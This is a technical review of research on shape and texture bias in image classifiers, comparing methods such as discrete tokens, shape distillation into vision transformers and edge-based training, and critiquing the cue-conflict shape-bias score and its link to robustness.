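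Adding Top-K to pretrained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks, without further training, raised their shape-bias scores. When it kept 10% or 20% of activations, the scores matched or exceeded those of leading vision transformers. The main paper gives no ImageNet accuracy for these altered networks, so the drop in accuracy could be large.

To measure clean accuracy, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, three times each. After the second block, they added a Top-K layer that keeps 20% of activations. Another version replaced the surviving values in each channel with their average, so only their positions carried detail.

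| Network | Set 1, clean | Set 1, stylized | Set 2, clean | Set 2, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% ± 0.5 | 49.3% ± 1.5 | 81.3% ± 1.7 | 52.4% ± 2.2 |
| Top-K | 89.4% ± 0.6 | 55.4% ± 0.8 | 83.4% ± 0.9 | 59.7% ± 0.6 |
| Top-K, averaged values | 84.9% ± 0.3 | 56.8% ± 1.7 | 75.5% ± 2.5 | 53.1% ± 1.0 |

Top-K adds no weights, and the training was otherwise the same, so model size and training recipe do not explain its gains. Averaging the values kept most or all of the improvement on stylized images in set 1 but very little in set 2. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 and 5.8 points. The locations where a channel responds strongly are therefore informative, but classifying ordinary photographs also requires information about how strongly it responds.

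Li and colleagues chose ten classes with distinctive shapes, which unusually favours a shape-biased network. Few pairs of such classes differ mainly in texture, as two dog breeds with different coats can. The gains on clean images may therefore not carry over to all of ImageNet.

### Discrete tokens for a vision transformer

A vision transformer normally receives every pixel value in a patch. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, argue that each patch then contains so much local detail that the transformer has little need to learn how patches fit together. They add a much coarser description of each patch, taken from a fixed list called a codebook. An encoder network turns the patch *x* into a list of numbers *z*(*x*), and the patch receives the number of the closest codebook entry *v*:

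$$k=\arg\min_{j}\;\lVert z(x)-v_j\rVert$$

Choosing one of the codebook's 1,024 entries for a 16×16 patch conveys at most 10 bits of information, while the patch itself contains 768 colour values. The encoder and codebook are trained beforehand, without class labels, to compress and reconstruct ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions keep the shapes of objects but often contain local texture that the originals lack.

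The transformer receives the chosen entry, a list of 256 numbers, along with a pixel description reduced to 32 numbers. The table compares this input with several alternatives for ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet.

| Input | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.7% | 10.4% | 28.6% | 53.5 |
| Pixels and discrete tokens | 79.5% | 19.4% | 34.6% | 46.2 |
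| Discrete tokens only | 78.7% | 22.2% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Discrete tokens only, small encoder | 76.6% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 58.6 |
| Pixels and continuous CNN features | 78.6% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 57.7 |

Adding discrete tokens nearly doubled accuracy on stylized images and raised the shape-bias score from 42% to 62%. This is the only one of the structural changes with both a large, clearly reported rise in that score and a clean-accuracy result on full ImageNet.

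The encoder's added size does not seem to explain the shift toward shape. An encoder with only 13% as many weights did almost as well on stylized images. It lowered clean accuracy by two points, so the encoder's size matters more for ordinary photographs. Adding continuous features from a CNN with the same architecture as the encoder gave no benefit, and the shape-bias score was only about 30%. However, those features summarised the whole image, so they may differ from discrete tokens in ways other than being continuous.

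Mao and colleagues also removed the position embeddings, which encode each patch's position in the image. Clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.5% for the ordinary transformer and from 79.5% to 56.3% for the one with discrete tokens. The second network therefore depends much more on how patches are arranged, as the proposed explanation predicts.

The gain in clean accuracy is small enough that a different training recipe can match it. The comparison between the two networks is fair because both used the same augmentation, but the ordinary ViT-B/16 reached 79.6% on clean images with a different combination of augmentations. With those augmentations it scored only 10.9% on stylized images, so the better recipe did not bring the same improvement in shape recognition.

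Adding discrete tokens still helped with larger training sets, but by less. After pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K, it raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.4% and accuracy on stylized images from 13.6% to 18.1%. Using only discrete tokens lowered clean accuracy to 83.4%. The tokens can lose small objects and parts, so Mao and colleagues keep some of the pixel information.

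## Can a vision transformer learn shape from a teacher without losing accuracy?

Mao and colleagues' discrete tokens change a vision transformer's input, whereas distillation keeps the input the same and gives the network an additional training target. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which has usually already been trained. If the teacher recognises objects by shape, the student may learn to do so too, even if it trains only on ordinary photographs.

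Transformers may be better suited than CNNs to learning shape from a teacher without losing accuracy. A transformer already predicts from an extra vector, the class token. Adding another such vector lets it make a second prediction, so it can learn the true label with one and the teacher's answer with the other.

### The distillation token

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, introduced this second vector to improve accuracy, not shape recognition. Their transformer, DeiT, uses Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design, but heavy augmentation helps it train well on ImageNet alone. DeiT-T has 5 million weights, DeiT-S has 22 million (about as many as ResNet-50) and DeiT-B has 86 million.

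The usual form of distillation, called soft, compares the two networks' full lists of class probabilities:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}\big(\psi(Z_s),\,y\big)+\lambda\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(\psi(Z_s/\tau),\,\psi(Z_t/\tau)\big)$$

*Z*<sub>s</sub> and *Z*<sub>t</sub> are the logits of the student and the teacher, ψ turns logits into probabilities, and *y* is the true label. CE is cross-entropy, and KL measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher assigns higher probabilities to. This division shrinks the gradients, and the factor τ² makes up for that.

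Hard distillation keeps only *y*<sub>t</sub>, the teacher's most probable class, and treats it as another label:

$$L_{\text{hard}}=\tfrac12\,\text{CE}\big(\psi(Z_s),\,y\big)+\tfrac12\,\text{CE}\big(\psi(Z_s),\,y_t\big)$$

A student with a single output is trained to match both labels with that output, and the labels sometimes conflict. Suppose the teacher classifies a photograph of a fur coat as a poncho, and the student gives fur coat a probability of 0.6 and poncho 0.3. The loss is ½(0.51) + ½(1.20) ≈ 0.86. The student can lower it to its minimum, 0.69, by giving each class a probability of 0.5. The loss is the same as with Li and colleagues' split label at γ = 0.5, except that the second class comes from a teacher instead of a second photograph.

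The distillation token removes the conflict. It joins the sequence alongside the class token, exchanges information with it and with the patches through self-attention, and has its own classifier at the end. The loss becomes

$$L=\tfrac12\,\text{CE}\big(\psi(Z_{\text{class}}),\,y\big)+\tfrac12\,\text{CE}\big(\psi(Z_{\text{distil}}),\,y_t\big)$$

The network can now predict "fur coat" from one token and "poncho" from the other. At test time, one can use either prediction or add the two sets of probabilities.

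Touvron and colleagues trained each DeiT for 300 epochs. The teacher was a CNN with 82.9% accuracy.

| Training | Output used | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Class token | 72.2% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Soft distillation | Class token | 72.2% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Hard distillation | Class token | 74.3% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| Hard, with distillation token | Class token | 73.9% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
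| Hard, with distillation token | Distillation token | 74.6% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Hard, with distillation token | Both | 74.5% | 81.2% | 83.4% |

Most of the gain comes from hard distillation, and the extra distillation token adds only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The student also seems to learn some of its teacher's way of classifying. A CNN teacher with 81.7% accuracy produced a DeiT-B with 82.7%, while a transformer teacher with 81.8% produced one with only 81.9%. Without a teacher, DeiT-B classified 13.3% of test images differently from a CNN with 82.9% accuracy. After distillation from that CNN, this fell to 11.2% for the class token and 10.0% for the distillation token.

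### A token for shape

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) first trained DeiT-T and DeiT-S directly on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S reached a shape-bias score of 93%, close to the 95.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured in people, but both networks became much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

They then replaced the distillation token's teacher with Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, and called the token a shape token. They still trained the class token on the true labels. The table adds Touvron and colleagues' results for ordinary DeiTs, which are the basis for the last column.

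| Network and training | Output used | Clean accuracy | Shape-bias score | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, ordinary | Class token | 72.2% | – | – |
| DeiT-T, stylized images | Class token | 40.5% | 87% | −31.7 |
| DeiT-T, shape distillation | Class token | 71.8% | 35% | −0.4 |
| DeiT-T, shape distillation | Shape token | 63.4% | 44% | −8.8 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | Class token | 79.8% | – | – |
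| DeiT-S, stylized images | Class token | 52.5% | 93% | −27.3 |
| DeiT-S, shape distillation | Class token | 75.3% | 39% | −4.5 |
| DeiT-S, shape distillation | Shape token | 67.7% | 47% | −12.1 |

Naseer and colleagues say that all their networks in this comparison were trained on Stylized-ImageNet. However, the class tokens' high accuracy suggests that the distilled students were trained on ordinary photographs and only their teacher was trained on stylized ones.

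Distillation avoided most of the accuracy loss from direct training, but there is still a trade-off between the class token and the shape token. Switching from the class token to the shape token raises the shape-bias score by eight or nine points and lowers accuracy by about the same amount. Naseer and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the two tokens combined, and they leave how best to combine them to future work.

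### How much accuracy is lost?

The class token of DeiT-T lost almost no accuracy, while that of DeiT-S lost 4.5 points. The losses are larger when compared with ordinary distillation from an accurate CNN teacher, where the class tokens reached 73.9% and 80.9%. Using the shape-biased teacher instead lowered class-token accuracy by 2.1 points for DeiT-T and 5.6 for DeiT-S.

The teacher probably explains part of this. It classifies only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and because the two tokens share all the transformer's layers, features learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes may interfere with the class token. The shape tokens are still more accurate than their teacher, by 3 points for DeiT-T and 7.5 for DeiT-S.

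Differences in training length may explain some of the rest. Touvron and colleagues report accuracies after 300 epochs, while Naseer and colleagues do not say how many epochs they used. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 300 raised the accuracy of distilled DeiT-T by 2.1 points and distilled DeiT-S by 1.4, with both tokens combined.

Naseer and colleagues used no augmentation when training networks directly on stylized images, because further changes distorted the shapes and made training unstable. In Touvron and colleagues' experiments on ordinary photographs, removing just Mixup and CutMix lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 81.8% to 75.8%. Some of the 27 to 32 points of accuracy lost in direct training may therefore come from missing augmentation rather than from the stylized images. Training a DeiT on ordinary photographs without augmentation would show how much.

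### How much of the teacher's shape bias arrives?

The teacher's shape-bias score is 81%, and the shape tokens reach 44% and 47%. Dividing the tokens' scores by the teacher's would overstate the effect of distillation, because an ordinary DeiT already favours shape to some extent. Naseer and colleagues show the ordinary networks' scores only in a plot, where DeiT-S scores higher than ResNet-50.

If DeiT-S started at about 22%, the score of ResNet-50, its shape token closed 25 of the 59 points between student and teacher, or 42%. This is a rough upper limit, because a higher starting point means a smaller share. From 35%, the token would have closed 12 of 46 points, or 26%. So probably well under half of the teacher's additional shape bias reached the shape token, and less reached the class token.

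It isn't clear that the class tokens gained any shape bias. Their scores of 35% and 39% fall within the range of 28% to 45% that different studies have reported for ordinary ViT-B/16 transformers. ViT-B/16 is much larger than DeiT-T or DeiT-S, so this comparison is loose, and a matched DeiT baseline is needed. Mao and colleagues had a matched baseline, and their discrete tokens raised both shape bias and clean accuracy in a single output.

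### Are the two tokens really different?

Naseer and colleagues checked whether the tokens had learned different features by comparing their final states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The class and shape tokens had a similarity of 0.35 in DeiT-T and 0.68 in DeiT-S. With an ordinary teacher, the class and distillation tokens had a similarity of 0.96 in DeiT-T and 0.94 in DeiT-S.

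The tokens clearly differ, but this may be because the teacher is often wrong rather than because one token represents shape and the other texture. An ordinary teacher agrees with the true labels most of the time, so both tokens learn nearly the same task. A teacher that is wrong much more often would make the tokens differ more, whatever the reason for its mistakes. Distilling from an equally inaccurate CNN without a shape bias would distinguish between these explanations.

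Naseer and colleagues also used the tokens to find objects in photographs from Pascal VOC. They turned each token's attention into a mask by keeping the patches that received most of it. They scored each mask with the Jaccard index, the area shared by the mask and the object divided by the area covered by either. For example, a mask of 60 patches that covers 40 of an object's 50 patches scores 40/70, or 57%.

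| Training | Output used | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | Class token | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary | Class token | 32.2% | 29.2% |
| Stylized images | Class token | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| Shape distillation | Class token | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Shape distillation | Shape token | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The distilled networks located objects best, although they were never trained on object outlines. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to learning shape, but mask quality did not closely follow shape bias. Direct training on stylized images gave by far the highest shape bias but worse masks than distillation and, for DeiT-T, slightly worse masks than ordinary training. The class token also did almost as well as the shape token. Distillation from any CNN might improve the masks, since CNNs are built to respond to particular places in an image, but the experiment included no ordinary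 CNN teacher to test this.

### How can ordinary photographs convey a teacher's shape bias?

A student trained on ordinary photographs never sees how its teacher classifies an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains how the student could still learn the teacher's preference for shape or texture. A label gives only the correct class, while the teacher's probabilities also show how close each photograph is to the boundary between classes. Matching those distances limits where the student can put its own boundary.

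A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a network scores "cat" as *a* × shape + *b* × texture and answers "cat" when the score is positive. One cat photograph has a shape value of 2 and a texture value of 1, and another has 1 and 2. A student that uses only texture (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) classifies both correctly, so the labels give it no reason to change. A teacher that uses only shape gives them scores of 2 and 1. To match these, the student needs

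$$2a+b=2 \qquad\qquad a+2b=1$$

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is the teacher's own rule. Ojha and colleagues give the general version of this argument for linear classifiers. A neural network can match the same scores in far more ways, so it may copy the teacher's outputs on ordinary photographs without learning the teacher's rule.

The form of distillation matters in this example because hard distillation would give the student only the teacher's top class, "cat" both times, which the student could match using texture alone. Naseer and colleagues describe distillation as guidance through soft labels, but they adapted DeiT's method, which normally uses hard labels. If their shape token learned only from the teacher's top class, that might help explain why so little of the teacher's shape bias transferred.

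Ojha and colleagues tested shape bias directly. Their teacher was again a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, with a shape-bias score of 81%, and their student was a ResNet-18, which scores 21% without distillation. The student trained only on ordinary ImageNet. They tried three kinds of distillation, in which the student matched the teacher's class probabilities, its features in a middle layer, or its final features using a contrastive loss. Matching probabilities and the contrastive loss both raised the student's score, and giving distillation more weight raised it further, especially when matching probabilities. The paper shows the distilled students' scores only in a plot.

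Ojha and colleagues ran a similar experiment with colour. They trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours, then measured how often teacher and student networks gave the same answer before and after a colour change. The teacher did so for 92.5% of images, and a student trained without the teacher did so for 71.3%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but without altered colours, reached 82.1%, closing about half the gap.

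Two checks support the view that the effect came from the teacher. A teacher without the colour training produced much less consistent students. Artificial soft labels, made by adding noise to the true labels, helped only slightly, so softer targets alone do not explain the effect.

Transfer worked less well between different architectures. A vision transformer teacher with a shape-bias score of 61.5% barely changed the score of a ResNet-18 student. Naseer and colleagues distilled from a CNN into a transformer, a direction Ojha and colleagues did not test for shape bias. Touvron and colleagues' results suggest that transformers learn well from CNNs, at least for accuracy.

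Partial transfer also seems common for other biases. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained teacher models with methods meant to stop them relying on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird. The student models generally relied on these cues more than their teachers did, and larger teachers did not reliably help. Transfer worked best when teacher and student were similar in size. These findings combine language and image tasks and do not cover texture, but like the shape results, they show that a student can match its teacher's answers on familiar data without becoming equally resistant to misleading cues.

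### Two networks that teach each other

A teacher trained on stylized images still depends on style transfer, even if its student doesn't. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *InBiaseD*, avoid it by giving one ResNet-18 ordinary photographs and another the edges of the same photographs. A Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, produces the edge images. The two networks learn at the same time, and each serves as the other's teacher. The loss for the network that sees photographs is

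$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{photo}},\,p_{\text{edge}}\big)+\gamma\,\lVert z_{\text{photo}}-z_{\text{edge}}\rVert^2$$

Here *p* is a network's class probabilities and *z* is its features. The edge network has the same kind of loss, with the two networks' roles reversed. After training, Gowda and colleagues keep only the network that sees photographs.

They tested the method on STL-10, which has ten classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also tested the TinyImageNet networks on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The middle row of the table is a control in which both networks received ordinary photographs. All figures are averages over three runs.

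| Training of ResNet-18 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0% | 62.2% | 15.1% |
| Two photograph networks | 82.5% | 64.1% | 15.2% |
| Photograph and edge networks | 84.7% | 65.7% | 17.6% |

Clean accuracy rose by about 3.5 points on both datasets. Roughly half of that gain came from just adding a second network, but nearly all of the improvement on renditions depended on the edges.

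How much of this is due to shape is less certain. The largest gain came in a test of colour, which edge images do not contain. When Gowda and colleagues tinted each STL-10 class a different colour during training and removed the tints for testing, accuracy was 14.7% with ordinary training and 57.3% with the edge network. Edge images also keep a good deal of texture, such as the edges of individual strands of fur. The network did better than the baseline on TinyImageNet photographs restyled in four ways, which suggests some reduction in texture reliance, but Gowda and colleagues did not run a cue-conflict test.

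### A teacher that sees only changes in brightness

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, September 2026) reported a similar experiment on full ImageNet. The teacher learned from recordings made by an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness at each pixel. Edges produce strong signals as the image moves across the sensor, while uniform areas produce none. An existing dataset supplied event recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor, so the teacher could receive the recording while the student received the matching photograph.

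The teacher and student were both ResNet-34s. The student used soft distillation with a weight α in place of λ. Kihara and colleagues compared this student with one whose teacher received only black-and-white edge maps, and with a network trained on both ordinary and stylized images.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Clean accuracy | Shape-bias score | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 21.2% | 23.7% |
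| Event teacher and true labels, α = 0.2 | 69.7% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| Event teacher only, α = 1 | 53.5% | 48.7% | 24.5% |
| Edge-map teacher and true labels, α = 0.2 | 71.2% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 72.2% | 42.8% | 30.8% |

The event teacher raised the shape-bias score by 16 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Removing the true labels strengthened both effects. A student with an ordinary ResNet-34 as its teacher reached 74.7% accuracy, so distillation itself did not cause the drop. The event teacher is much weaker, with only 48.4% accuracy on event recordings, so its mistakes may have lowered the student's accuracy, as the stylized teacher's mistakes may have done with DeiT-S.

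Training on ordinary and stylized images together did better than event distillation on all three measures. Kihara and colleagues argue that stylized training has an unfair advantage on the cue-conflict test because style transfer also produced the test images. Geirhos and colleagues used different style-transfer algorithms for the training and test images, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it. The advantage also cannot explain why stylized training did better on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains real drawings.

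Kihara and colleagues froze each network and trained a new final layer on 19 other datasets. The network trained with event distillation averaged 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 72.6% for the network trained partly on stylized images. Event distillation may therefore produce more widely useful features, even though it lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

Other CNNs also lost clean accuracy, from 3.1 points for a large ConvNeXt to 13.1 for VGG-16. A stronger training recipe for ResNet-34 raised the ordinary network to 75.9% but the event student only to 70.8%, so the gap grew from 4.2 to 5.1 points. All these students had a single output, which had to match both the true label and the event teacher. A transformer with a separate token for the event teacher might lose less, though DeiT-S had a separate shape token and its class token was still 4.5 points less accurate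 than with ordinary training.

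## Does a higher shape-bias score mean less texture use or more robustness?

Results from several studies weaken two assumptions about the shape-bias score. Many of the experiments described so far treat a higher score as evidence that a method reduced texture use. Some researchers also assume that a network with a higher score will be more robust to noise, blur and bad weather.

The score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shape. Suppose two networks each classify 100 cue-conflict images:

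| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

Network A has the higher score, but B gives the shape answer twice as often. If A had given 30 shape and 50 texture answers before a change in training, its score would have doubled from 38% to 75% even though its number of shape answers stayed the same. The Texture-Penalized Prototype Network's score also nearly doubled, mainly because it gave fewer texture answers.

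### Problems with the test images

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* argues that the cue-conflict images are also flawed. Style transfer copies feature statistics from the texture picture, and these can include pieces of outline. To check for this, the researchers compared networks' accuracy class by class on cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the supposed textures was related to accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain some shape. However, some classes may be easier than others in any kind of picture, which would produce a similar relation.

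The two cues are also not equally visible. In one image, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a clock texture hides a bear. When 22 people labelled both cues in a sample of these images, they named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment partly because they found some textures hard to name.

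A third problem is that the test allows only 16 categories. If a network's top prediction is "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, the test uses the most probable of the 16 instead. With all 1,000 classes allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs predicted the shape's category in 4% of images and the texture's in 21%. With the restriction, the figures were 20% and 30%. The restriction can still have little effect on the final score. It raised ResNet-50's score by only three or four points, to 22%.

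### Showing one cue at a time

The researchers built a replacement test from 6,000 photographs in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each shape image, they cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For each texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

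The new measure, called sensitivity, uses the position of the correct class when a network ranks all 1,000 classes by probability:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of images and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the rank of the correct class for image *i*. Each image contributes 1/*r*<sub>i</sub>, so a network that ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images has a sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 ≈ 0.58. Sensitivity is calculated separately for shape and texture images, so a network can score high on both or low on both.

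The BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches cannot take in an outline and, as expected, had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72.

The researchers tested 32 ResNet-50s that differ only in training. The table shows seven of them, with the old score beside the new measures. The accuracy of the split-label network is Li and colleagues' own figure, and that of the adversarially trained network comes from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

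| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Shape-bias score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 74.6% | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ordinary | 76.7% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Split shape and texture label | 76.9% | 31% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive learning (SimCLR v2) | 74.9% | 25% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
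| 600 epochs with Mixup, CutMix and other changes | 80.1% | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training with large changes | 56.1% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape-bias score but the lowest shape sensitivity. The 600-epoch network has a slightly lower shape-bias score than the ordinary network but is much better at recognising both shape and texture. A higher score therefore doesn't reliably mean that a network recognises shape better.

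The table also shows that, after the final round on ordinary photographs, the network with stylized training still had a shape sensitivity of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training. Its shape-bias score, however, had fallen back to 23%, losing nearly all its gain. The split-label network had practically the same sensitivities, although its score was eight points higher. In both cases texture sensitivity fell only slightly, so these networks became better at using shape without losing much of their ability to use texture.

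Across all 32 networks, clean accuracy rose with both shape and texture sensitivity. The researchers conclude that using both cues improves accuracy. This is plausible, but a generally better classifier would probably do better on outlines and texture patches anyway. The most accurate networks also combined several training changes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using both cues.

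The relationship between the old score and accuracy depends on which networks are compared. Accuracy fell as the score rose among ResNet-50s with different training, but rose with the score among different architectures with similar training. When the researchers reduced the precision of ResNets' calculations from 32 bits to 2, accuracy and both sensitivities fell, yet the shape-bias score rose, which would suggest that the damaged networks had become more like people.

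### Limits of the replacement test

No image in the new test contains conflicting shape and texture cues, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which it would follow if the two conflicted. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, so equal sensitivities don't mean that a network gives equal weight to a cat's outline and its fur.

The researchers combine the two sensitivities into a shape preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both. This ratio, too, can rise because texture sensitivity falls. The contrastive network in the table has a shape preference of 58%, compared with 50% for ordinary training, but most of the difference comes from worse recognition of texture.

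Part of the evidence for the new test is that four kinds of training meant to encourage shape use all significantly raised the shape preference it measures. This argument assumes the training had its intended effect. The evidence also depends on the choice of classes, because none of the four increases was significant for classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture. The test is most informative about objects with one dominant cue, which many ImageNet classes do not have.

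### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead remove a cue from an ordinary photograph. If accuracy drops sharply, the network depended on that cue. They also point out that people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Their experiment used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. They smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges, removed colour, or cut the photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object. Twenty people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and chose from written category names or answered "not clear". Each person saw only one version of any given photograph.

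The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with text.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
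| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and have no built-in bias toward texture. The comparison of the two ResNet-50s supports the second claim, because modern training more than doubled the accuracy kept after the 6×6 shuffle without a change in architecture. Training data also matter. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, while networks trained on medical images often depended on colour.

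The claim about local shape is less well supported because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the edge structure. Jiang and colleagues found that the order can reverse when the alterations are closer in strength.

Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the borders between shuffled pieces onto the intact photograph. With an 8×8 grid, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when only the borders were added and 7% after a full shuffle. The false edges explain a large part of the loss, but not all.

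The 16 categories are also broad, and the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Smoothing did more harm on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy per class. It kept 24% after the 6×6 shuffle, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Texture is still important for some classes, including bath towels and Chesapeake Bay retrievers.

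### Where the two critiques agree and differ

Both studies find that outlines leak into the cue-conflict textures, and they find little sign of a strong texture bias in the ordinary ResNet-50. Both also find that training can change how a network uses the cues without changing its architecture.

Burgert and colleagues test which cue a network needs when the rest of the photograph is available, while *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* tests which cue is enough by itself. Its outline drawings contain both the overall outline and smaller parts, so they can't test the claim that networks depend mainly on local shape. The paper also criticises Burgert and colleagues' removal method for not fully accounting for fine texture. When applied to the same ResNet-50s, that method didn't show the expected shift towards shape after shape-promoting training, but this is evidence against the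 method only if the training did shift the networks towards shape.

Neither study rules out the preference that Geirhos and colleagues observed. A network may recognise a cat from either its fur or its outline, lose little accuracy when one is missing, and still answer "elephant" when a cat has elephant skin. The cue-conflict test remains a reasonable way to measure which cue a network favours, if one also reports how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture. Kihara and colleagues supplement it with tests on images stripped of colour and texture and on photographs with shuffled or rotated patches.

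### Is shape bias what protects against corruptions?

Training on stylized images often raises both the shape-bias score and accuracy on corrupted images. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks become more robust because they use shape more, but the variety of styles in the training images could explain the robustness instead.

Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training ResNet-18s on several kinds of image from 20 ImageNet classes. Edge maps show an object's contours without its texture or any variety of style. Stylized edges add painting styles to those maps. Another set blends the stylized edges equally with the original photograph, restoring much of the natural texture. Every network except the ordinary one trained first on its special images and then on those images together with ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences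 in general ability are unlikely to explain the results.

The table gives the classifiers' answers to 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption. The shape-bias scores are calculated from these answers.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
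| Stylized | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy on corrupted images but only 22 shape answers. Robustness was much more closely linked to the use of styles than to shape, which is why Mummadi and colleagues call the greater shape bias a by-product.

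They compare networks by their number of shape answers. Part of their argument depends on this choice, because the edge-map network uses shape more than the stylized one by that count but less by the shape-bias score. The main conclusion holds with either measure, since the blended network has a lower score than the edge-map network and is 17 points more accurate on corrupted images.

One hundred cue-conflict images is a small sample, but larger tests showed the same pattern. With ResNet-50, edge maps raised shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 58.0% to 52.2%. In an experiment with 200 classes, using edge maps before stylized training raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

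These experiments show that more shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, but they don't rule out that it can help. Edge maps look very different from photographs, so training on them may have harmed features that would otherwise help the network classify corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the best training images vary widely in style but still resemble natural photographs. This would explain why the blend worked so well and why styles from other photographs were almost as effective as paintings.

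They also found that an ordinary network already contains useful features for corrupted images. They kept its convolutions fixed and used blurred training images to adjust only the scale and offset of each channel in the normalisation layers. Accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same adjustment with stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network seems to have had both kinds of feature but given them too little weight.

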